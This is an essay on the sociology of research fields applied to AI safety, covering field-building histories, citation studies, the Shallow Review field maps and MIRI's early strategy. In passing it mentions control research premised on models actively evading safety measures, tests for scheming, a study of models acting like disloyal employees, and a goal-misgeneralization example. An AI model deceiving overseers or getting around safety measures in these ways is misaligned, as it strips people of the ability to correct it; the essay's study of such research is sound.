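In the early 1970s, Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins described the stages a successful group passes through. It begins as a loose network of people who read one another's work and correspond about a problem. Some of them then gather at one institution with their students and form a cluster. According to the summary of Mullins's account in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, the students eventually become successful themselves, and the new approach becomes too big for one institution. The cluster then disperses, leaving an established specialty with members in many places. Most groups never reach this last stage. The groups that reach it have a research programme, meaning a supply of further problems that their methods can address.

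Mullins first worked this out by studying the phage group, the microbiologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. He built on the historian Derek de Solla Price's idea of the invisible college, an informal network of researchers at different institutions who work on the same problems and keep in touch.

Staff leaving the laboratory where an agenda started could be a sign of failure, but Griffith and Mullins would also expect it at the stage when an agenda is becoming a specialty. One can tell which by checking whether the people who left are still doing the same kind of work. Company laboratories are harder to interpret, because a cluster in a company may stay together long after a university cluster would have dispersed. Doctoral students eventually have to leave and often take the method to a new university, whereas a company can keep its researchers for as long as it can pay them.

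The *Social Research Glossary* also lists objections to the whole approach. One is that researchers who study invisible colleges tend to assume that the wider science has accepted work that circulates within a group. Another is that they assume rapid growth requires such a group, without explaining why the group forms. The first objection matters for AI safety, where all the readers of a forum can know an idea for years while most machine-learning researchers have never heard of it.

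### Building a field on purpose

People in AI safety have gone to this literature for advice. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, asked Frickel what practical use his theory might have. Frickel replied that as a recipe for changing a science it was "still under development". He thought the most likely users were academics who wanted to redirect their own fields, and he warned them against believing that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but they win when their supporters build alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat challengers.

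Frickel's example was the American dispute over climate change. Opponents of climate science organized first and blocked policy. Scientists responded with better data and refined theories, but they also became better organized. The example supports him only in part, because the opponents won political battles without converting climate scientists. It is better evidence of how organization affects legislation than of how it affects which ideas prevail inside a science.

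He also acknowledged that the case studies he relied on describe one movement in detail but cannot show what holds for movements in general, so he wanted comparisons across disciplines and over long periods. He suspected that movements come in waves, as political protests do, because an early one builds networks and creates opportunities that later ones can use. Social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, for instance, and universities created degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If he is right, several AI safety agendas that start within a year or two of each other may all have benefited from the same networks and opportunities rather than succeeding independently.

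In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons in the histories of young fields. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a funder, and chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He mainly concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

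He studied bioethics most closely. Philanthropists and other early funders spent roughly $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The new Kennedy Institute of Ethics had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, bioethicists had written the textbook, and the share of schools requiring a course had risen to 84%.

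The money for bioethics arrived after American doctors had given up collective authority over medical ethics. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association treated ethics as a matter for each physician's conscience, so when courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to bioethicists. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who points out that European medicine faced the same disruptive technologies. But medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained second-rank figures. The comparison suggests that funding works best when no established group wants authority over the subject. AI safety had a similar advantage in its early years, when few machine-learning researchers wanted to study superintelligence, but new agendas today have to compete with established ones.

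Another success was law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions. The legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. A fellowship programme put 16 of its 33 fellows into academic posts. One participant recalled that important work was easy in those years because hardly anyone had applied economics to family law or bankruptcy before. So Manne was organizing at a time when the field had many unsolved but manageable problems, which is close to what Mullins means by a research programme.

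Neoliberalism, the movement to revive free-market economics, also followed a plan. Friedrich Hayek persuaded funders to support scholars and intellectuals for decades before expecting political results. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the movement's success may be that its policies benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. The same strategy might fail for ideas that don't benefit rich people. Muehlhauser's explanation conflicts with Collins's view that funders have little say in which positions win, but it fits Wentworth's complaint that AI companies choose safety theories for convenience.

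Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology both grew very slowly. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and dismissed the neighbouring sciences, whose scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist's history, researchers who studied the freezing of tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser acknowledges that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful, and he is unsure whether the hostility made much difference.

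These histories show that deliberate field-building can work, but not how often. Muehlhauser calls most of them quick impressions, and he looked mainly at fields with good written histories, which small failures rarely get. AI safety is also a poor natural experiment for testing the lessons of these histories, because Muehlhauser expected his employer, which was the field's dominant funder, to apply them first to research on AI risk. If AI safety agendas have grown through fellowships and workshops, one reason is that their funders already believed in these methods.

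### Tight circles and bridges

Collins expects creative people to come from tight circles, in which everyone knows everyone else and argues constantly. The sociologist Ronald Burt thinks nearly the opposite. People in a tight circle mostly tell one another things they already know, so he thinks someone who connects two groups with little other contact has the advantage. That person hears ideas in each group that would be new to the other. Burt calls the gap between such groups a structural hole.

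One study tested the two models directly, using two leading journals, one in financial economics and one in research on language, speech and hearing. The researcher used co-authorships and acknowledgements to work out who was in touch with whom. Collins's model predicted creative success better in financial economics, while Burt's did better in language, speech and hearing. The researcher's suggestion that the two fields foster different kinds of creativity is plausible, but two cases are too few to show which features of a field favour which model.

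Both are interdisciplinary fields that combine abstract and applied work, as AI safety does. AI safety may contain both patterns. Agent foundations depends on concepts that a few people have developed together, so researchers there may benefit from belonging to a tight circle. Evaluations of dangerous abilities require knowledge of computer security and biology, so people who can connect those fields to AI may have an advantage. The same method would be hard to use on company researchers, however, because much of their contact with colleagues never appears in published acknowledgements.

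*Positioning Knowledge* (Upham, Rosenkopf and Ungar, 2010), a much larger study, suggests that researchers can get some of both advantages. It analyzed more than 113,000 articles from 41 management journals. Articles that belonged to a school of thought received about 15 more citations on average than other articles. Within a school, those between its centre and its edge did best, with nearly three more citations. Their authors had an audience that shared their vocabulary, and they also brought in ideas from elsewhere.

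The benefit of belonging to a school is probably smaller than it looks from citations, because a school is partly defined by its members citing one another more than they cite outsiders. The advantage of being between the centre and the edge of a school is more informative, because it comes from comparing members with other members. It would be a reason for a new AI safety researcher to join a recognized agenda while keeping up with some other subject.

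### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. Such a death is more likely than a retirement to be the cause of later changes in the scientist's field, because scientists may time their retirement to suit the state of their work.

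To define each scientist's subject, the researchers took the papers on which the scientist was senior author in the last five years of life. For each paper, an algorithm found others with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords, without using citations or co-authorship. This produced 3,076 small subfields. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by star scientists of about the same age who were still alive, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the death.

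After a star died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. People who had never worked with the star published about 9% more, and within five years this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that later ranked among the most cited 1% for their year. The new authors were mostly newcomers to the subfield, and few had competed with the star there. They worked on the subfield's main questions but used more recent ideas from elsewhere and tended not to cite the star.

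Stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal health grants in their last five years, and another three were journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist. In support of this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by less than 4% in the other stars' subfields. Collaborators may also protect a subfield after the star is gone. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' output grew by about 14% where researchers' co-authorships were loosely connected and 7% where they formed cliques, but this difference could be due to chance.

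This evidence is stronger than anything in the case histories, and it partly contradicts Collins. He expects a great thinker's pupils and close rivals to divide up the thinker's legacy, but in these subfields outsiders took the lead. The contradiction is partial because an average subfield had only about 76 papers, which makes it closer to a single research question than to a school. Pupils could lose the lead on many such questions and still run the school.

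If the result carried over to AI safety, a dominant leader would unintentionally deter capable outsiders from an agenda, and the leader's departure might help the agenda. But AI safety leaders seldom die in mid-career. They change jobs, often because an agenda is failing or a company has lost interest in it, so a decline after they leave is weak evidence of the effect of losing them.

The study has other limits that matter for AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping could be useful in a very new field, because shared assumptions let results accumulate. They also expect insiders to take over when a subject needs costly, specialized equipment, and they leave open whether the same pattern holds in companies. Some AI safety research needs access to the largest models, which only a few companies can provide, so who takes over there may depend more on employers than on reputation.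 This objection is weakened a little by subfields that relied on large clinical trials, which are also costly to organize. They showed effects of similar size, though the estimates were imprecise.

The outsiders published about as much in total as before, which means they had moved their effort from other subjects. A sudden influx of newcomers to one AI safety agenda could likewise leave another short of people.

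### What crowding does to new ideas

A large body of existing work can deter newcomers, just as a famous person can. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers cannot judge each on its merits and instead make sense of new work by relating it to papers everyone already knows, so researchers tie their own work to those papers. They also argue that when new ideas arrive too quickly, each attracts a few readers before the next ones appear, and none gets enough attention to spread through the whole field.

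The citation records fit this account. A subject's 50 most-cited papers kept a more stable order from year to year when the subject published more papers. On a scale where 1 means no change in order, the estimate was 0.25 for subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those that published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

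Chu and Evans also asked whether new papers disrupted earlier work or developed it. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the papers it drew on. In subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of new papers were more disruptive than not, compared with 27% in subjects with 10,000 and 13% in subjects with 100,000. The few new papers that became famous in large subjects did so suddenly. Papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in the largest.

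Large subjects are also old ones, so their leading papers may change little because the subjects have already settled on their best ideas. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the effects of size and age. Publishing ten times as many papers made the list of leading papers more stable by about as much as 15 years of ageing did. Experienced authors in electrical engineering also cited the best-known papers more often as the subject grew, so the change did not come only from a new generation with different habits. Chu and Evans concede that their data cannot exclude other causes.

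A writer in Physics Today's *its all too much* wondered whether broad categories such as applied physics could produce misleading correlations. Applied physics changed greatly in the decades after 1960, when the laser had just appeared. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) used finer divisions within physics and also linked large fields with less attention to disruptive papers.

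Other research supports a general decline in disruption but suggests that AI may be an exception. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Exceptions often came from young or fast-changing fields. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while its output was growing quickly, but another found the opposite for AI patents. Three of the five researchers who collected the studies had published the best-known one reporting a decline, and they are openly critical of work that disputes it, so their count of studies is more useful than their judgement of that work.

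A study of 143,000 AI researchers found that those who moved from universities to industry went on to publish less disruptive work. This may be because companies direct researchers toward projects that are less likely to fail, or because they keep their most original results secret. Published papers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The implications for AI safety depend on where the field's boundary is drawn. AI as a whole is among the ten largest subjects that Chu and Evans studied, and AI safety is far smaller. A researcher who reads mainly other safety researchers is in a small field where a new idea can still gain a following gradually, while one who tries to follow all of machine learning is in a very crowded field. AI safety's output is growing fast, so it should become harder for new ideas to gain a following there too. Preprints and forum posts could speed up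 this change by adding to what people feel they must read, or slow it if readers use recommendations and comments to find unfamiliar work. Citation databases miss most of that activity.

Even a fixed list of leading papers would not confirm Collins's law of small numbers, because the 50 most-cited papers in a subject could all belong to one school or be spread over twenty. Chu and Evans give evidence that attention concentrates as a field grows, which Collins's argument requires, but they do not show that it concentrates on three to six positions.

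### Predictions beyond Collins

The research on other sciences adds five predictions to the five drawn from Collins.

6. Agendas will grow after their leaders change how they present them. An agenda should gain followers once its leaders describe it as an answer to a worry that others in the field already have, even if its methods stay much the same. If the followers came first and the new description later, Frickel and Gross would be wrong about the cause.

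7. Successful agendas will spread beyond the place where they began. Former students and junior colleagues should carry the methods to other institutions and lead groups of their own. An agenda that lasted for decades within one company would not fit the stages that Griffith and Mullins describe.

8. Agendas that serve wealthy backers will grow faster. If Muehlhauser is right about neoliberalism, research that helps companies sell or defend their products should outgrow research that does not, even when experts rate the two equally highly. Collins expects rivalry among researchers to matter more.

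9. Outsiders will move in when a dominant leader leaves. Former collaborators should publish less on the leader's questions, and people from other areas should publish more. The clearest cases would be departures for personal reasons, since those say least about the state of the agenda.

10. Rapid growth will strengthen the papers that are already famous. As output rises, the list of most-cited safety papers should change less from year to year, and the few newcomers to it should arrive suddenly. If the list kept changing despite much greater output, AI safety would be an exception to the pattern that Chu and Evans found.

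## Field maps: how many agendas AI safety has

Collins predicts that only about three to six positions in one attention space will last. Testing this on AI safety requires a count of its positions. Researchers have published several maps of the field, mostly to help newcomers and funders understand it, and their counts range from three to more than seventy. The field grew between the earliest and latest maps, but the counts differ mostly because some maps divide it more finely than others.

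### How the Shallow Reviews were made

The fullest maps are the three annual Shallow Reviews by Arb Research and its collaborators. Each groups agendas under nested headings. A typical entry summarizes the work, explains how it is supposed to help, names some researchers and critics, lists recent papers, and gives a rough estimate of how many people work on it full time.

The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, included any agenda that its lead compiler had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. It had about 200 links. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the team started with the previous year's list, collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They also searched conferences and the preprint server arXiv for safety research by people who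 don't post on the forums. They spent about an hour on each entry, gave their criterion for inclusion as "vibes", and ended with about 300 links.

The 2025 team searched more systematically. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and LessWrong's posts on AI. A language model filtered out the irrelevant links from some 3,300 candidates and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The team then reclassified the filtered list by hand. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The finished review had about 800 links and 70 agendas.

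The number of links rose from 300 to 800 mostly because the search improved. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count only to 360. A longer list of agendas is therefore weak evidence that the field split into more schools in 2025.

The headings also changed. The four main ones in the 2023 review were understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory, with a further section for organizations with miscellaneous efforts. The 2024 team added safety by design and remarked that much of the best work was in the miscellaneous section, which suggested that something was wrong with their scheme. In 2025 they replaced the division between understanding and control with one between black-box work, which studies and adjusts a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internal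 computations. Evaluations had become so numerous that they got a main heading. The team also tried using software to sort the papers into clusters, but the results weren't good enough to use.

A less visible change, from grouping some work by researcher to grouping it by method, matters more for Collins's theory. The 2024 map had entries for particular people and their groups, such as David Krueger's laboratory and an Anthropic team under Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes its agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", and lists such researchers' papers under different methods. This probably helps newcomers choose what to work on, but it makes Collins's schools harder to see, because they consist of leaders and followers.

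### What the reviews miss

The compilers say that they are not specialists in most of what they cover, that they use only public information, and that they mainly capture work that is already clear enough to write papers about. They warn that leaving out a researcher or paper is not strong evidence against its relevance. They also doubt that they found most of the technical criticism of each agenda, and they generally left out critiques posted on social networks. These gaps make the reviews less useful for finding out who opposes whom.

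The staff figures are rough guesses. The 2024 review estimates that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment, the everyday adjustment of commercial models. That is about twice the 2025 estimate, though nothing suggests that half of them left. The 2024 review also listed Alex Altair's agent foundations project with one to ten staff, and Altair replied that the average for the year was two.

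Some entries contained plain errors. A reader who seems to work for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, checked its entry in the 2025 review. All three listed works had false titles, although the links led to real work under other names. One listed critique did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers had used language models for filtering, classification and formatting, one simple task at a time, and had checked the results closely but missed these errors. Three wrong titles among 800 works hardly affect a count of papers, but an invented critique is more serious if the purpose is to identify rival schools.

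Omissions can also make active agendas look abandoned. The 2024 team initially left out Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI. He had been in the 2023 review and was still doing the work. The team restored his entry after he mentioned this in a comment.

### Three directions or seventy agendas

In 2022, Chin, a participant in the alignment research programme Refine, wrote a newcomer's guide that divided the field into only three paradigms, based on how researchers expect advanced AI to arise. Researchers in the oldest paradigm expect a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving its own source code. Most of this research came from MIRI. Those in the prosaic paradigm expect larger versions of existing neural networks to be enough, and their work includes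 debate, interpretability and training language models to be honest. Those in the most recent paradigm expect AI to resemble the brain, and they draw on neuroscience and evolutionary biology.

Chin warned readers to take this scheme "with a huge grain of salt". Although it had only three categories, a reader from outside the field asked why brain-like AI was one of them when, as far as the reader knew, the idea had no peer-reviewed literature or significant following. The reader also asked why seed AI was considered so central.

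Other field maps use different units. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, also from 2022, mostly lists organizations and gives the size of each, so a team of four to six people gets its own row, as a large company does. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI arranged *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) by topic. It puts RLHF, the inference of goals from behaviour, and the training of models on written principles under one heading, value learning. The 2025 Shallow Review divides the same techniques among several agendas. Both arrangements are valid, because researchers who use these techniques share an aim but have different methods and often different colleagues.

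### The dispute over whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

Chin called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of shared methods, values and model achievements that researchers use to judge which problems are worth solving. Chin meant that alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Some go further and call the field non-paradigmatic, because the problem may never be definite enough for everyone to agree on one approach.

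If AI safety is pre-paradigmatic, most of its current agendas should eventually give way to one. If it is non-paradigmatic, several could coexist indefinitely, as Collins expects in philosophy.

An alignment researcher from outside effective altruism objected that only one community calls the field pre-paradigmatic. The researcher had met the claim almost exclusively on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and in courses written by effective altruists, and concluded that it revealed more about that community than about alignment. The researcher also thought the community had reasons to keep the field pre-paradigmatic. Several of its funders had said they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research, and forum readers gave more votes to first steps toward a new paradigm than to results obtained with an old one. People who reject every existing paradigm also need not read the research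 done within those paradigms, or consider policies that the research might support but that could divide the community and upset its donors.

Someone suggested in reply that interpretability and the study of biased training data were paradigmatic, while agent foundations and Christiano's proposals were not. The objector answered that the large tribe of machine-learning researchers supported the first two, but that the others were also paradigmatic within the smaller tribe of effective altruists and their allies.

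The objection rests on one person's reading. That person rarely visited the EA Forum and had a stake in the question, as a writer of papers that use existing paradigms. Counting who uses the term, and where, would give better evidence. The remark about tribes is more useful because it shows that the answer depends on whose agreement counts, just as Collins's law depends on where the community's boundary lies.

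One reader of the 2023 review argued instead that alignment has plenty of perspectives but too little convergence between the people who hold them. Many of their disagreements are hard to settle by experiment today. Often it isn't even clear what the disagreements are, or whether two people who use different language are thinking about the same thing. This is compatible with the survey in which researchers accurately predicted how their colleagues would rate various directions, since someone can know that a colleague has a low opinion of debate without knowing why.

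Agendas sometimes converge. In a passage that closes the 2025 review, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, recalls that research partnerships had drifted apart over a decade because people's tastes differed. Then, one spring, his conversations with his usual colleagues changed, and they seemed to have reached "a shared space". Collins expects positions that lose support to unite, and agent foundations had recently lost its team at MIRI. The timing fits, but one person's impression isn't enough to establish that lost support was the reason.

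### The effective number of agendas

Counting agendas treats one with two papers as the equal of one with fifty-seven. The effective number takes size into account. It is the number of equally sized groups that would be as concentrated as the actual unequal ones. To calculate it, find each group's share of the total, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

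Suppose four agendas have 25 papers each. Each share is 0.25, the squared shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number is 4. Now suppose one agenda has 70 papers and the other three have 10 each. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the effective number is about 1.9. The papers are about as concentrated as they would be if they were split evenly between two agendas.

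The 2025 review gives the number of outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, for each agenda. It also has separate lists for individual companies, which largely cover work that belongs to the agendas anyway. Without those lists, there are 772 outputs in 74 agendas, grouped into seven families:

| Family | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% |
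| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 202 | 26.2% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 23.7% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.4% |
| Work on many interacting agents | 6 | 62 | 8.0% |
| Getting AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 3.2% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% |

The squares of the seven shares add up to 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5, in the middle of Collins's range. The same calculation on the 74 separate agendas gives 42. The largest of these agendas, attacking current models to see how they fail, has 57 outputs, only 7% of the total.

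Some works are listed more than once. An Anthropic study of models that behave like disloyal employees appears twice under attacks on current models and once under tests for scheming. These repeats have little effect on the figures. If the list of attacks had 40 entries instead of 57, the figure for agendas would rise from 42 to 45, and the figure for families would still be 4.5.

The choice of what to count matters more. Iterative alignment has only 18 listed outputs, because the people who do it mostly adjust products and don't publish. Counting staff instead would give it far more weight and lower the effective number of agendas. Collins's theory concerns attention, which neither papers nor staff measure directly.

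The count depends most on how agendas are grouped. The 2024 review placed both evaluations and interpretability under understanding existing models, and recombining them reduces the effective number of families to 2.9. Chin's three paradigms reduce it further, to about 1.2, if the theory family counts as the successor to seed AI, Byrnes's agenda as brain-like AI and everything else as prosaic. This sorting is crude, but a better one would still leave prosaic work as by far the largest group.

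Agendas can also be grouped by the problems they address. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches them to 13 problems, with 128 matches because one agenda can address several. The effective number of problems is 6.6, and three problems account for 62% of the matches: goals that go wrong in unfamiliar situations, a superintelligence that fools its supervisors, and values that are hard to specify.

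| Way of grouping | Groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, by Chin's three paradigms | 3 | 1.2 |
| Outputs, by family, with evaluations and interpretability joined | 6 | 2.9 |
| Outputs, by family | 7 | 4.5 |
| Matches with agendas, by problem | 13 | 6.6 |
| Outputs, by agenda | 74 | 42 |

As with the German Idealists, anyone who groups the agendas after seeing the results can choose a grouping that confirms Collins's law or one that refutes it. The tester therefore has to define what counts as a position beforehand, and the definition should follow from the theory. A heading that a compiler invents to keep a long list readable is not a school, because nobody has to defend it or find successors to carry it on.

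### Agendas that appeared, merged and vanished

Collins's law concerns survival, so a test also has to follow agendas from one map to the next. Names are a poor guide because they can change. The 2024 team renamed the 2023 review's "prosaic alignment" entry "iterative alignment" because they thought people should get a label they would accept. They added that Christiano had written about aligning "prosaic AI", and that later writers had used "prosaic" to describe the alignment instead of the AI.

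The lists of inactive agendas are unreliable too. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the 2023 review, put debate in a "graveyard" and noted that it now went by other names. Two years later, debate was listed under its own name again, with six outputs. One of the other names was externalised reasoning oversight, which means making a model reason in readable English so that people can check it. The 2023 review listed this as a live agenda at Anthropic, and the 2024 review put it among agendas with no public outputs that year. In 2025, after companies had released models that reason at length before they answer, much the same idea appeared as chain-of-thought monitoring, with 17 outputs.

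An agenda can outlive its organization too. The 2024 review declared MIRI's agent foundations team inactive but noted that some members were continuing elsewhere, and in 2025 agent foundations had its own entry with ten outputs. The compilers also listed the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team as defunct. A reader objected that the whole team had gone and that OpenAI no longer seemed to be pursuing the team's goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers answered that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda.

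The clearest merger involved two plans for AI whose actions come with proofs of safety, one proposed by David Dalrymple and the other by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. The 2023 compilers hoped the plans would merge, and in 2024 they listed them together as "guaranteed safe AI" while noting big differences between the teams. The merger was partly the compilers' doing, but the researchers had also begun to publish together. It is slight evidence against Collins's view that groups unite when they are losing support, since this agenda had more than $10 million in announced funding and an estimated 10 to 50 staff.

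Some agendas seem to have faded. QACI, a plan to give an AI a purely mathematical goal, had an entry in the 2023 and 2024 reviews but no heading in 2025. The same is true of cyborgism, which aimed to make alignment researchers more productive by pairing them with language models. New agendas can also grow quickly. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, first appeared as an agenda in the 2025 review, which listed 17 outputs on it. The lead compiler of the 2023 review thought the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

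### Counting positions by a fixed rule

Collins's theory suggests three conditions for calling an agenda a position. It should have named opponents who reject its main premise, because schools form by opposition. It should have recruits beyond the group that started it, because a school needs successors. It should also appear as active work in all three annual reviews, even if its name changes. Complaints about a single technique don't count as opposition, so the 14 agendas within interpretability remain one position unless their supporters reject one another's premises.

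Some agendas do rest on conflicting assumptions. One assumption behind iterative alignment, according to Arb Research, is that a model would find it hard to deceive people at its first attempt. Control researchers start by assuming that models are misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures. When the 2024 team reported a continuing turn toward control, one reader called it giving up on alignment. Another replied that control widens the margin of safety and gives researchers more time to get useful work out of capable models.

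Applied to the longest-running agendas, the rule gives these results:

| Agenda | Critics named in the reviews | Recruits | Position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Alfour and others | Teams at most AI companies | Yes |
| Interpretability | Casper, Hobbhahn and others | More than 100 staff | Yes |
| Evaluations | Hubinger, Casper and others | More than 100 staff, some in government | Yes |
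| Control | Jozdien | From Redwood to Britain's AI institute and three large companies | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | Christiano, Wentworth and others | Groups at several companies and nonprofits | Yes |
| Agent foundations and related theory | Matolcsi | A few, including Altair's small team | Yes, narrowly |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Gleave | 10 to 50 staff | Yes, narrowly |
| Assistance games | Only a summary of past problems | 10 or more staff | Doubtful |
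| Brain-like AI | None found | None: one researcher | No |

Seven agendas pass, one more than Collins's upper limit, but the total depends on several borderline cases. Iterative alignment has critics and a large staff but no leader who speaks for it, so it is hardly a school in Collins's sense. Researchers can also run evaluations whatever they believe about alignment, and the 2024 compilers thought evaluations were arguably not safety work. Without these two, the total is five. Keeping both and adding assistance games could bring it to eight.

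The evidence of opposition is thin in places. One reader of the 2024 review asked the compilers to remove Adam Gleave's criticism of guaranteed safe AI because it gave no reasons, and pointed out that another supposed critique of the same agenda only summarized it. Byrnes's agenda has had neither critics nor recruits, yet it has lasted as long as the seven others. But the three annual maps cover only two years, and one determined person can keep an agenda going for that long. The need for successors would matter much more over one of Collins's generations.

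The rule is also new, and anyone who applies it to the existing reviews already knows roughly what they contain, so it will give a fairer test on future maps. Chain-of-thought monitoring and emergent misalignment are too recent to pass but could qualify within a few years. Collins would then expect some of the older positions to lose their recruits. The compilers have considered replacing the annual review with one they update continuously. If they do, someone will have to save dated copies so that readers can tell which agendas disappeared.

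## Founding documents and public debates: how alignment research divided

The field maps list critics for most agendas, but they cannot show whether an agenda began in opposition to anybody. Founders' writing from the time is better evidence because it is dated and often identifies the position they reject. If Collins is right, we should find that founders defined new agendas against a rival, and that the two sides shared teachers, employers or friends before they fell out.

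Many people in the field would give a simpler explanation, that researchers changed direction because they learned something new from large language models. Dates can sometimes help distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, so neither could have started an argument that people were already having in 2013.

### MIRI's turn to mathematics

The aims of MIRI have changed several times since Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI (2024) describes its own history in roughly these stages:

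| Period | Main activity |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | Early work on alignment |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with human extinction and clear thinking |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations |
| 2017–2020 | New alignment research that relied more on engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Smaller projects, public dialogue and a search for better plans |
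| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

Yudkowsky at first assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. When he decided this was false, he stopped trying to hasten AI and adopted a new goal he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that keeps humane values while it repeatedly improves itself.

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematical side of Friendly AI. One problem it studied was the Löbian obstacle. A system that reasons by formal proof cannot in general prove that its own methods of proof are trustworthy, so it has trouble proving that a successor using the same methods would be safe to build.

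The reasons for the change were practical. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach, and MIRI couldn't match their prestige. Few people could do good research on strategy, but a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft within hours of its appearance. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser proposed leaving most outreach to others, including Stuart Russell.

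MIRI divided the work among allies and appealed to what mathematicians already enjoyed, as Frickel and Gross would recommend. It did not attack a rival approach to alignment in either document, and hardly any existed. The plan was productive, at least by MIRI's own measure. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI did roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined.

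### The argument of October 2013

Six months after the announcement, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser for a meeting because he and two friends kept complaining to each other about MIRI's strategy. The friends, both then at Stanford, were Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now heads Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript of the meeting.

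Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued mostly about what could justify trusting an advanced AI. Steinhardt hoped for statistical guarantees, based on extensive testing, that would limit the chance of bad behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that such a guarantee holds only for situations like those tested. Suppose an AI has the goal of producing smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. After 10,000 successful trials, its programmers conclude that it makes people happy. Later it becomes powerful enough to fill the world with smiling faces directly, and it no longer needs happy people. Its goal has stayed the same, but the programmers misunderstood it.

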